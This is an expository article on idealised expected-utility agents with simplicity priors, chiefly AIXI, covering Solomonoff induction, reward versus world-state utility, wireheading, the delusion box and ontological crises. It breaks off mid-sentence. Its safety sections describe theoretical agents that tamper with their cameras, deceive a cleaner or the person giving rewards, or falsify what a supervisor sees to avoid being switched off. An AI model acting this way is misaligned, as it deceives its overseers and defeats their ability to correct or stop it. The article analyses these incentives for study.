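# How expected-utility maximisers with simplicity priors act under uncertainty

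## The agent, its hypotheses and its prior

An expected-utility maximiser with a simplicity prior is an idealised decision-maker that takes the action whose possible outcomes are best on average, weighting them by probabilities from a rule that favours hypotheses with short descriptions. Ray Solomonoff published the rule in 1964 as part of a theory of prediction. In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined it with decision theory to define an agent called AIXI, which he described in full in a 2005 book. Most of the exact results about such agents concern AIXI or its close relatives. Much of the interest in them concerns safety, because an agent of this kind starts out ignorant of its world, considers a vast number of hypotheses, and can often test them only by taking actions, some of which are dangerous.

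### Expected utility

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the action leads to it. The rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates it with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella:

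| Action | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

The walker takes the umbrella. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If being encumbered is worth 4, being wet 2 and being free 8, the three outcomes rank as before, but the expected utility is now 4 with the umbrella and 4.4 without it, so the walker leaves it at home. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes a choice.

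The rule takes the probabilities as given. A walker can get the 0.6 from a weather record, but an agent in a completely unknown world has no such record. The simplicity prior is a proposed source for the agent's first probabilities.

### Hypotheses as programs

In this theory a hypothesis, or environment, is a program that reads the agent's actions one at a time and after each one outputs what the agent perceives next. For example, a program for a chess opponent reads a move and outputs a reply. The description length of a hypothesis is the number of bits in the shortest program that gives the same outputs for the same actions.

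The same measure applies to data. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, contrasts a string of a million ones, which a few words describe, with a random string, which one can only spell out bit by bit. In symbols, the description length of a string $x$, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is

$$K(x) = \min_p\,\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits and $U$ is the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs.

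A simplicity prior gives a hypothesis written as an $n$-bit program a weight of $2^{-n}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. For these weights to work as probabilities, their total must not exceed 1. If every binary string counted as a program, the total would be infinite, because the $2^n$ strings of each length $n$ would together contribute 1. The prior therefore allows only a prefix-free set of programs, in which no program is the beginning of another, and this keeps the total from exceeding 1. Telephone numbers follow the same rule, which lets an exchange tell when a caller has finished dialling.

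Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of the programs 1, 01, 001, 0001 and 00001. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, which add up to 31/32. The general proof assigns each program a stretch of the line from 0 to 1, made up of all the numbers whose binary digits after the point begin with that program. The program 1 gets the stretch from 1/2 to 1, 01 gets the stretch from 1/4 to 1/2, and 001 gets the stretch from 1/8 to 1/4. A program of $n$ bits gets a stretch of length $2^{-n}$, equal to its weight. Two stretches could overlap only if one program were the beginning of the other, which the rule forbids. All the stretches therefore fit side by side on a line of length 1, so the weights cannot add up to more than 1, a result called the Kraft inequality.

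The weights also have a reading in terms of chance: $2^{-n}$ is the probability that $n$ flips of a fair coin spell out a particular program of $n$ bits. Solomonoff used this to assign probabilities to data. The Solomonoff prior of a string $x$ is the probability that the reference machine, reading coin flips as its program, produces output that begins with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

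The asterisk means that the output may continue in any way after $x$. The sum includes every program that reproduces the data, except those that only add unread bits to another. A second version of the prior sums over probabilistic hypotheses, each with weight $2^{-K}$. The two versions agree up to a constant factor, and recent work such as *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) uses them interchangeably. In both, the probabilities of all possible next observations can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output, and the shortfall is called the semimeasure loss.

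### Learning from observations

The agent learns by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave the latest observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. A hypothesis that makes definite predictions gives each observation a probability of either 1 or 0, so for such hypotheses the update deletes the refuted ones and rescales the rest.

Suppose an agent has just three hypotheses, of 3, 5 and 8 bits, and an observation refutes the shortest:

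| Hypothesis | Weight | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (3 bits) | 1/8 = 32/256 | 32/41 ≈ 0.78 | 0 |
| B (5 bits) | 1/32 = 8/256 | 8/41 ≈ 0.20 | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 |
| C (8 bits) | 1/256 | 1/41 ≈ 0.02 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 |

B and C both become far more probable, but the odds between them stay at 8 to 1. An observation that two hypotheses predicted equally well multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change. However many such observations the agent makes, the odds between B and C remain those set by the prior.

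Hutter's lecture slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the role of the prior with a classic puzzle. One hypothesis is that all emeralds are green, and another is that emeralds found up to 2020 are green and later ones are blue. Every emerald found before 2020 fits both, but the prior favours the first because the second needs extra bits to state the date and the change of colour. An agent's action can play the same role as the date. Two hypotheses may agree about everything except what happens when the agent presses a certain button, and until it presses the button or finds indirect evidence, the prior alone determines their relative odds.

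Where the observations do keep coming, learning is fast. Solomonoff proved that if some computable process $\mu$ generates a binary sequence, the gap between the predicted and the true probability of the next bit shrinks to zero. The squared gaps, added up over an infinite sequence, have an expected total of at most

$$\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

up to an additive constant. That is about 0.35 for each bit of the process's description. For a process that takes 100 bits to describe, the total is about 35, so on average the prediction can be wrong by 0.1 or more at no more than about 3,500 steps in the whole infinite run. The theorem needs only one assumption about the process, which is that it is computable.

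### The choice of reference machine

Description lengths depend on the language in which one measures them. A hypothesis that takes ten bits on one machine may take a thousand on another. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every string $x$,

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

The proof relies on $U$ being universal, which means it can run an interpreter for $V$. Placing that interpreter in front of the shortest program for $x$ on $V$ gives a program for $x$ on $U$. The constant is the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on $x$. Swapping the two machines gives the same bound in the other direction, perhaps with a different constant.

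For prediction, this is a real guarantee, but only in the long run. Suppose the interpreters take 1,000 bits. The weight of a hypothesis can differ between the two machines by a factor of up to $2^{1000}$, and after only a few observations the two predictors may disagree about almost everything. But the 1,000 bits add only about 350 to the bound on the total squared error over an infinite sequence. Both predictors converge on the truth, and the choice of machine affects only how much error each makes along the way.

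The guarantee does not extend to action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a bad choice of prior can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI and its environment take turns. At step $t$ the agent outputs an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$. The reward is a number, and the agent's utility is the sum of its rewards up to the end of its lifetime at step $m$. (Other agents of this family have utility functions about other things.) In current notation, Hutter's formula for the action is

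$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum takes one sequence of actions and percepts, from step 1 to step $m$, and adds up the weights of all the programs $q$ that would output those percepts in response to those actions. The first $t-1$ steps of the sequence are the agent's actual history, so a program that contradicts the past contributes nothing. Excluding these programs is the Bayesian update. The formula omits the usual rescaling of the remaining weights because dividing every option's value by the same number does not change which is largest.

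The bracket to the left of that sum is the total reward the agent would still collect in this future. Each $\sum$ further left averages over the percepts that might arrive at one step, and each $\max$ picks the best action at one step. The $\arg\max$ at the far left returns the action that starts the best plan. The agent takes that one action, receives a real percept, and repeats the calculation.

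Maximising and averaging alternate because actions and percepts alternate in time, and the agent controls only its actions. The $\max$ for a later action stands inside the sum over earlier percepts, so the later choice can depend on what the agent has already seen. Suppose the walker with the umbrella can first consult a perfect forecast. If it shows rain (probability 0.6), she takes the umbrella and gets 5. If it shows no rain, she leaves the umbrella and gets 10. Her expected utility is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. If she had to choose before seeing the forecast, her best expected utility would be 5. The forecast therefore raises her expected utility by 2, although reading it brings no utility in itself.

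AIXI explores for the same reason. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues stress in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that AIXI's formula contains no bonus for novelty. An exploratory action scores well only if what the agent learns is likely to raise its later rewards, and the agent stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment.

The number of steps the agent looks ahead strongly affects how it acts. In Hutter's example, an agent plays a series of chess games and is rewarded only for winning. If it maximised only its next reward, it would play very badly, because almost no single move brings any reward. For agents without a fixed lifetime, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, use a discount function, which gives later rewards less and less weight so that the total stays finite.

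Hutter also proves that the formula is equivalent to a choice among policies. In this version, each policy that fits the agent's past actions is run against each program that fits the past percepts. The policy's score is the sum of the total future rewards from these runs, each multiplied by the program's weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, and AIXI follows the policy with the highest score. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) expresses the same idea compactly by combining the weighted hypotheses into one "mixture environment", in which AIXI is the optimal policy.

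The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility across all its hypotheses, and never picks one hypothesis to treat as true. In the earlier example, B and C have probabilities 8/9 and 1/9. Suppose one action has utility 1 if B is true and 0 if C is true, while another has utility 0 if B is true and 10 if C is true. Their expected utilities are about 0.89 and 1.11, so the agent takes the second action, even though B is eight times as probable as C. The simplicity prior sets only the probabilities, so a large enough difference in utility can outweigh a hypothesis's low probability.

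### An agent no computer can run

No program can compute description lengths, and Catt gives a computer-checked proof. If such a program existed, another program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose description length is at least $m$. This second program would need to contain only the number $m$, which takes about $\log_2 m$ bits, plus some fixed code. For large $m$, it would therefore be far shorter than $m$ bits and yet describe a string that has no description shorter than $m$ bits, which is a contradiction.

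AIXI is even harder to compute than Solomonoff's predictions. Those predictions are "limit computable", meaning that a computation can approximate them by repeatedly revising its answer until it settles near the right value, though nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is not limit computable, for two reasons. Two actions may have exactly the same value, and such ties are hard to detect. The usual definition of value over an infinite future is also conditional on the agent surviving forever. They avoided both problems by accepting any action within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best and by defining value recursively, one step at a time, which makes the resulting agent limit computable. Hutter had earlier constructed AIXI*tl*, a version that considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps. It is computable, but its computation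 time is of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$, which is too long for practical use.

Theorists still study AIXI, mainly as a limiting case. Genewein and colleagues state that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. Another agent may do better in a particular environment. The result is true almost by definition, since AIXI maximises that average, and it is only as persuasive as the prior. But AIXI is useful for finding faults. It has unlimited computing power and flawless Bayesian reasoning, so if it behaves badly, the cause must be the prior, the utility function or the decision rule.

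AIXI also serves as a standard for agents that can be run on real computers. Catt compares it to an exhaustive search of all possible chess games, which no machine can carry out but which helped lead to practical chess programs. One scaled-down version of AIXI, with a much smaller class of hypotheses, learned to play tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified poker without knowing the rules in advance. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and they compare it to thermodynamics, which is not enough on its own to design an engine.

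## Reward, history or world: what the utility function is about

AIXI values only the rewards that arrive with its percepts. This utility function is separate from its prior. Two agents that give the same weights to the same programs will learn the same things from the same observations, but they can still act differently if one values a number on its input channel and the other values something in the world.

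An agent in charge of a room with a camera can take one of three actions. It can tidy the room, which works nine times out of ten. It can also tape a photograph of a tidy room over the lens or feed an old recording into the camera's cable, either of which always produces a tidy picture. The table gives the expected utility of each action for three agents that share a prior and know what their actions do.

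| What the agent values | Tidy the room | Cover the lens | Replay a recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward: 1 for a tidy picture | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| History: 1 for a tidy picture, unless the agent has covered the lens | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| World: 1 for a tidy room | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The reward agent tampers and is indifferent to the method. The history agent's utility function depends on the whole record of its actions and observations. Its designer anticipated the photograph but not the recording, so the agent replays the recording. The agent with a world-state utility function is the only one that tidies the room, because its utility depends on what happens in the world, whether or not the agent observes it.

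### Rewards and the delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) formalised the tampered camera as the "delusion box" in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Along with its ordinary action, the agent chooses a function that rewrites each observation before the agent receives it.

Their argument about reward agents compares two bounds. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that a delusion box exists, and let $r$, which is less than 1, be the average reward it expects if it leaves an existing box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$, since a working box delivers the maximum reward of 1. Not using it is worth at most $rP + (1-P)$, which generously assumes full reward in every world without a box. The first number exceeds the second once

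$$P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

For $r = 0.9$ the threshold is about 0.91, and the agent can push $P$ towards 1 by exploring. Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion for an agent that seeks a particular pattern of observations and for one that seeks to predict its next observation correctly. The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge, meaning observations to which its prior assigned low probability. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard restates these arguments and notes that they are not complete proofs.

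A person may also deliver the reward. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Anja Heinisch (2012) imagines an AIXI that receives a reward whenever a man called Bob presses a button. The agent can further Bob's goals, but it can also threaten or deceive him, or get someone else to replace him. Heinisch compares its task to maximising the height of bars on a screen, with no way to connect the bars to any pattern in the environment.

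As a remedy, Heinisch replaced the sum of rewards in AIXI's formula with a utility function that assigns a value to every possible history of actions and percepts. Reward agents are a special case in which the function adds up the rewards in the history. The designer's task is harder with this approach because they must decide the value of every history in advance, whereas a person giving rewards can wait and judge the results.

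Including the actions helps, because two histories may contain the same pictures but differ in how the agent produced them, so a function of the whole history can penalise tampering. But the designer has to recognise every form of tampering from the record alone, and the agent will exploit any form the designer missed, as the recording in the table illustrates.

### Mennen's construction

Alex Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012), a forum post replying to Heinisch, defines utility over the world instead of the agent's percepts. A program and a sequence of actions together determine everything that happens in the program's world, including what the agent never sees, so the utility function can take just those two as its inputs.

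Mennen writes $y$ for actions, $x$ for percepts, $U$ for the utility function, and $q(y)$ for the percepts that a program $q$ outputs in response to the actions $y$. In this notation the right-hand end of AIXI's formula, at step $k$ of a lifetime of $m$ steps, is

$$\cdots\max_{y_m}\sum_{x_m}\bigl(r(x_k)+\cdots+r(x_m)\bigr)\sum_{q\,:\,q(y_{1:m})=x_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Simply replacing the bracket with $U(q,y)$ would make no sense, because the bracket stands outside the sum over programs and there is no $q$ for it to refer to. But every program in that sum outputs the same percepts $x$, and so the same rewards. Moving the bracket inside the sum leaves the total unchanged:

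$$\cdots\max_{y_m}\sum_{x_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,q(y_{1:m})=x_{1:m}}\bigl(r(x_k)+\cdots+r(x_m)\bigr)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Now each program has its own copy of the bracket, and Mennen replaces it with the utility of that program's world:

$$\cdots\max_{y_m}\sum_{x_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,q(y_{1:m})=x_{1:m}}U(q,y_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Percepts no longer have value in themselves, but they still determine which programs remain in the sum, and later actions can still depend on them.

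The difference matters when two programs output the same pictures. Suppose the agent sees a tidy room, and two hypotheses fit everything it has seen. In one, 5 bits long, the room is tidy. In the other, 8 bits long, somebody has taped a photograph over the lens and the room is a mess. Their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. Suppose also that inspecting the lens costs 0.05 and tidying costs 0.2 but always works. For an agent that values a tidy room at 1, the options compare as follows:

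| Action | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 |
| Tidy without looking | 1 − 0.2 = 0.80 |
| Inspect the lens, and tidy only if necessary | 1 − 0.05 − 0.2/9 ≈ 0.93 |

The world-state agent inspects the lens, but an agent rewarded for tidy pictures has no reason to, because it already gets the full reward under both hypotheses. Changing the utility function can therefore make a pointless experiment worthwhile, even if the prior stays the same.

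In principle a history-based utility could produce the same behaviour. Given any $U(q,y)$, one can define the utility of a history $h$ as the average over the programs that fit it:

$$\bar U(h)=\frac{\sum_{q\text{ fits }h}U(q,y)\,2^{-\ell(q)}}{\sum_{q\text{ fits }h}2^{-\ell(q)}}$$

Multiplying $\bar U(h)$ by the total weight of the programs that fit $h$ gives Mennen's inner sum, so the two agents make identical choices. However, to write $U(q,y)$, the designer has to specify only what counts as a tidy room in each program. Writing $\bar U$ by hand would require calculating the probability that the room is tidy for every possible record of actions and pictures. The designer would be doing the agent's inference in advance, and the quantities involved are uncomputable.

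Mennen assumes that $U$ is bounded. Without a bound, the sum over infinitely many programs may not converge. Rewards drawn from a finite set of percepts are automatically bounded, but a function on programs may not be.

### An agent that postpones forever

If the lifetime is fixed at $m$ steps, the input to $U$ leaves out later actions, although these may also affect the world. Mennen therefore extends the lifetime to infinity and lets the agent compare whole policies. At each step, the agent takes the action after which the policies still available have the highest supremum of expected utility. The supremum is the smallest number that none of these policies' expected utilities exceeds, and there may be no policy that reaches it.

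In Mennen's example, an agent can do $a$ or $b$ at every step. If it first does $b$ at step $n$, its utility is $1 - 1/n$, so doing $b$ at step 2 gives 0.5 and at step 100 gives 0.99. If it never does $b$, its utility is 0. Doing $b$ immediately always gives less than 1, while waiting keeps open policies with utility arbitrarily close to 1. The agent therefore waits at every step, and its utility is 0.

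This utility function is bounded, since its values all lie between 0 and 1, but it is not continuous. The plans "first do $b$ at step $n$", for larger and larger $n$, show why. Every plan with $n > 50$ does $a$ at step 50, and the same reasoning applies to any other step, so the plans converge to "always do $a$". Their utilities approach 1, but "always do $a$" has utility 0. Mennen's condition requires that whenever a series of action sequences converges in this way, their utilities converge to the utility of the limit.

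Under that condition, some policy reaches the supremum, and the agent follows it. The proof takes a sequence of policies that converges to the agent's policy while their expected utilities approach the supremum. Far enough along the sequence, each policy's utility is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the agent's under programs that carry most of the weight. Under the remaining programs, the utilities may differ by the full range of $U$, but these programs have so little combined weight that they add less than $\varepsilon/2$ to the difference in expected utility. This last step requires $U$ to be bounded.

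Discounting can remove the discontinuity in this example. If each step of delay shrinks the payoff by a tenth, acting at step $n$ is worth $(1-1/n)\times 0.9^n$. These values approach 0, the utility of never acting, as $n$ grows, so the utility function is continuous. The best time to act is then step 4, which gives a utility of about 0.49. If a designer wants to keep a discontinuous function, Mennen suggests that the agent pick, at the first step, a policy whose utility is within some small $\varepsilon$ of the supremum and follow it forever. In the original example with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, doing $b$ at step 101 would be good enough.

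Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use almost the same example in a rigorous version of AIXI with a general utility function. Their function assigns values to histories, including those that end after finitely many steps, and they show that an optimal policy exists whenever the function is continuous. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, a forum essay about utility functions that apply to any possible universe, requires only half of this condition. Utility may jump upwards at the limit but may not drop, and a drop traps Mennen's agent.

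### Utility computed from a learned model

Hibbard had proposed another kind of world-state utility the year before. The agent first learns a model of its environment and then calculates utility from the model. Whereas Mennen's agent averages over all programs that fit the history, Hibbard's picks one, the most probable probabilistic program $q_0$. Such a program has internal states that the agent does not observe. If $z$ is a possible history of those states, the utility of the agent's history $h$ is

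$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

In Hibbard's approach, the agent learns its model of the world after it starts running, so the designer cannot name the model's variables in advance. The designer instead supplies specifications, such as a person's name, address and photograph, and an algorithm matches them to structures in the model. For example, a utility function might assign 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, which requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health in the model. The agent learns under a training utility function for an initial period, then switches to this one. If nothing in the model matches the specification, the agent fails or continues learning in case a match appears later.

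In the simpler of Hibbard's two small examples with a delusion box, the environment has a switch that takes a new random position every four steps. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the current position. It can observe the switch or use the box to overwrite its own observations. With unaltered observations, it predicts correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it overwrites them, it can only guess and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box alone.

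In the other example, three variables run through a cycle of seven configurations, with a 1% chance of a disruption at each step. The agent sees two of them and scores by matching the third, which it never sees directly. Its expected score equals the probability it assigns to the third variable's more likely value, so it benefits from getting that probability as close to 1 as possible. Overwriting the two visible variables would let undetected disruptions accumulate and make its estimate of the third worse.

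Ring and Orseau's results don't contradict Hibbard's, because they concern utility functions of observations alone. Hibbard's function also depends on actions, from which the agent can learn that some actions blind it. In his later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard adds that the utility at any moment must depend on the entire history, because the agent infers its model from all of it. He presents the two cases as demonstrations and does not claim a proof for a broad class of agents.

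### Does a world-state agent leave its camera alone?

Mennen writes that with the new formula "there is no danger of the agent wireheading". Wireheading means stimulating one's own reward signal directly. The word comes from experiments in which rats neglected food to activate a wire in their brain's pleasure centres. The formula supports a narrower version of the claim. Tampering that changes only the agent's percepts leaves $U(q,y)$ the same in every program, apart from any value that $U$ places on the tampering action itself. Such tampering could still affect the agent's later choices by changing what it knows. But an ideal Bayesian agent never expects to choose better with less information, so it expects no gain from blinding itself, just as the walker in the umbrella example never expects to do better without the free forecast.

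An agent that gains nothing by covering the lens may still have no reason to leave it uncovered. Hibbard points out that an agent that has learned an accurate model of a deterministic environment no longer needs observations to predict it, so it places no value on them. If nothing can ever make the room untidy again, the agent loses nothing by covering the lens and would do so for the slightest advantage elsewhere.

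The agent may also tamper with the camera as a means to an end, because world-state utility removes its incentive to deceive itself but not its incentive to deceive others. Suppose a cleaner watches the same camera and comes only when the picture shows a mess. An agent that wants a tidy room could get it cleaned by showing the cleaner a false picture of a mess. The agent has a similar motive if a supervisor would switch it off on seeing a certain picture.

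The camera and its signal are themselves part of the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes each state as an inner state plus a distortion that the agent can apply to its own signals. A utility function that depends only on the inner state gives the agent no incentive to delude itself. But the received reward is also a function of the complete state, and an agent that uses it as its utility function gets the maximum by fixing its reward at 1. So it isn't enough for utility to be a function of the world; it has to depend on the room and not on the signal.

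The model's accuracy also matters, though inaccuracy usually causes failures of a more ordinary kind. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry his hair with it.

An agent that can modify itself might tamper with its utility function rather than its camera. Hibbard proves that an agent which evaluates every future with its present utility function won't replace that function. For example, an agent whose utility function favours tidy rooms expects fewer of them if it switches to a function that favours something else. The proof assumes that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement.

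Heinisch examines agents that evaluate the future differently, using a deal called the Simpleton Gambit. The agent receives a utility function that is always at its maximum, in exchange for taking the same default action forever. An agent that scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step accepts if the promised utility outweighs what it gives up. An agent that judges everything by its final utility function always accepts. Judging the future by present values is therefore what protects an agent from accepting the gambit. Hibbard notes that his proof applies equally to utility functions that are not about the world.

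### Finding the room in every program

A difficulty with Mennen's construction is that $U(q,y)$ must return a value for every program, and programs don't come labelled with what they simulate. One might simulate particles, another might simulate furniture, and a third might generate the camera's pictures without simulating a room at all. A designer who wants a tidy room has to supply a procedure that finds the room in any program that contains one and assigns a value to the programs that don't.

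The agent's behaviour depends on how the utility function handles the remaining programs. If the utility function counts the picture as the room in the picture-only program, the agent again has a motive to tamper, in proportion to that program's probability. If it gives that program the same utility whatever the agent does, the program does not affect the agent's choices.

Learning doesn't remove the difficulty, because observations directly eliminate only programs that predict the wrong percepts, and a program can predict the right ones while representing the room wrongly. If the real world is too complex for any program in the class, as a world containing AIXI itself would be, the agent must work with approximations. Those that remain after learning are good at predicting percepts but may misrepresent what the agent values.

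*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* attempts such a procedure for a toy goal. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, and a glider is a small pattern that travels across it. An agent inside the Game of Life could count gliders, giving later ones less weight. To make the goal apply to any universe, the essay represents universes as infinite binary sequences and chooses a code that translates each sequence into a history of a grid. The utility function then counts the gliders among the cells that obey the Game of Life rule. Using a different code changes the weight of any universe by a bounded factor, and the bound depends on the description length of the translation between the two codes.

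A commenter replied that most of the difficulty remains in the code. In our universe, a glider might exist only as a pattern in the memory of a computer running the Game of Life, and a useful code would have to find it there. The commenter expected Solomonoff's method to discover the physics of the computer rather than a description at the level of gliders. The code could also produce false positives, since some random noise can be read as a history of the Game of Life. These problems are serious even for a goal with an exact mathematical definition, which "tidy" lacks.

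### When the agent's model of the world changes

Mennen's agent needs a value for every possible world before it starts. A designer might prefer to define the goal in one familiar model and have the agent translate that goal into any better model it finds. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines the problem this creates. An ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains, and an ontological crisis occurs when the agent adopts a new ontology in which its old goal may have no definite meaning.

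de Blanc's example is an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. AIXI avoids such crises because its goal refers only to percepts, which stay the same through every change of model. de Blanc considers this unsatisfactory, since designers care about the environment and any reward signal is only a stand-in for it.

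The proposed solution is a map $\phi$ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. It can be probabilistic, so that a new state corresponds partly to one old state and partly to another. The utility of a new state $s$ is then the average utility of the old states $s'$ to which it corresponds:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{s'}\phi(s'\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

De Blanc counts a map as good if it lets each model simulate the other. Translating a state of the new model into the old one, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and the two models should make matching predictions about the agent's sensor readings. A computer search adjusts $\phi$ and a second map in the reverse direction to minimise the total mismatch between the predicted probabilities.

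de Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it stands in a corridor of four squares and wants to be at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The search found several different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave this map:

| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
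|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponding old square | 1 | 2 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal was old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent goes to the right-hand end, as intuition suggests. The last row shows the same map applied to a goal de Blanc did not test. With that goal, the agent would go to new square 4 and consider the middle square about half as good, which is sensible, though other answers would also be reasonable.

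The corridor is an easy case because the two models are so similar. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states and becomes impractical for large ones. It still cannot handle the move from atoms to quantum physics, which motivated the problem. The search also matches the models only on their dynamics and sensor readings, so it may not preserve a distinction that people care about if that distinction has little effect on either.

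de Blanc also suggests translating a hand-written goal into every model in the agent's prior before switching the agent on. Applied to all programs, a successful translation of this kind would provide the $U(q,y)$ that Mennen's construction takes for granted.

### Utility without a complete description of the world

It may be a mistake to require a utility function to evaluate complete worlds. Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) criticises what it calls "reductive utility", the view that possible worlds are complete physical configurations of the universe and utility is a computable function of them. On this view, if the universe consists of quarks and the agent values beauty, the utility function must contain a procedure that detects beauty in arrangements of quarks.

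Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In their theory an agent assigns probabilities and utilities directly to events, such as "the room is tidy", and there need not be any complete worlds underneath. The main requirement is consistency. If two events $A$ and $B$ cannot both happen, the utility of "$A$ or $B$" must be their weighted average:

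$$U(A\text{ or }B)=\frac{P(A)\,U(A)+P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

For example, suppose the room can be tidy with the books on shelves (probability 0.3, utility 10) or tidy with the books in boxes (probability 0.1, utility 6). The utility of "the room is tidy" must then be (3 + 0.6)/0.4 = 9. An agent can also start with the 9 and never consider the books. If it later learns to distinguish shelves from boxes, the probability-weighted average of the two new utilities must be 9. Many pairs of numbers satisfy this, so the rule limits how the agent can extend its values to a finer description but doesn't determine a single extension.

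Demski also uses the theory to defend goals that continuity rules out. Suppose pressing a button at any time is worth 10 and never pressing it is worth −10. No program can compute this utility from the full sequence of days, because it would search forever if the button were never pressed. But the agent needs only a probability that it will press the button some day, which it can revise as days go by. In this simple case, it presses the button at once. Demski concedes that if delay brings some benefit, an agent that reasons this way could keep expecting to press the button later and never do it.

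In a review published with Demski's post, the reviewer accepts that ontology is a real problem for utility functions but thinks the theory only hints at a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and explain how observations change the utilities of those propositions. The reviewer also doubts that expectations are easier to compute than utilities. Suppose somebody picks a program at random and presses the button when the program halts. Anyone can simulate this process day by day, but no algorithm can compute the probability that the button is ever pressed, because that would require computing the probability that a random program halts.

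## When a risky experiment is worth it to the agent

Given an agent's prior and utility function, we can calculate whether it will run a dangerous experiment. A model with two actions and two hypotheses shows how. The model is an original illustration.

The agent can do something safe, with utility 0.9, or press an untested button. Under hypothesis A the button works, and the outcome has utility 1. Under hypothesis B the button destroys everything the agent values, and the utility is 0. Both hypotheses fit all the observations so far, so the prior alone sets their odds. If A is $k$ bits shorter than B, it has $2^k$ times the weight of B, and its probability is

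$$P(A)=\frac{2^k}{2^k+1}$$

Pressing the button yields a utility of 1 with probability $P(A)$ and 0 otherwise, so the expected utility of pressing is $P(A)$. The agent presses if $P(A)$ is above 0.9.

| Lengths of the hypotheses | Expected utility of pressing | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| B shorter by 4 bits | 1/17 ≈ 0.059 | Safe action |
| Equal | 1/2 = 0.5 | Safe action |
| A shorter by 3 bits | 8/9 ≈ 0.889 | Safe action |
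| A shorter by 4 bits | 16/17 ≈ 0.941 | Press |

A simplicity prior therefore doesn't inherently favour or discourage experiments. It raises the probability of the shorter hypothesis, which may be the one where the button works or the one where it is destructive. An agent that ignored length and gave A and B equal probability would choose the safe action in all four rows, so the simplicity prior makes the agent bolder in the last row. If the safe action were worth only 0.3, the agent with equal probabilities would press the button in every row, and the simplicity prior would make the agent more cautious in the first row.

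For a safe action of utility $s$, the agent presses when

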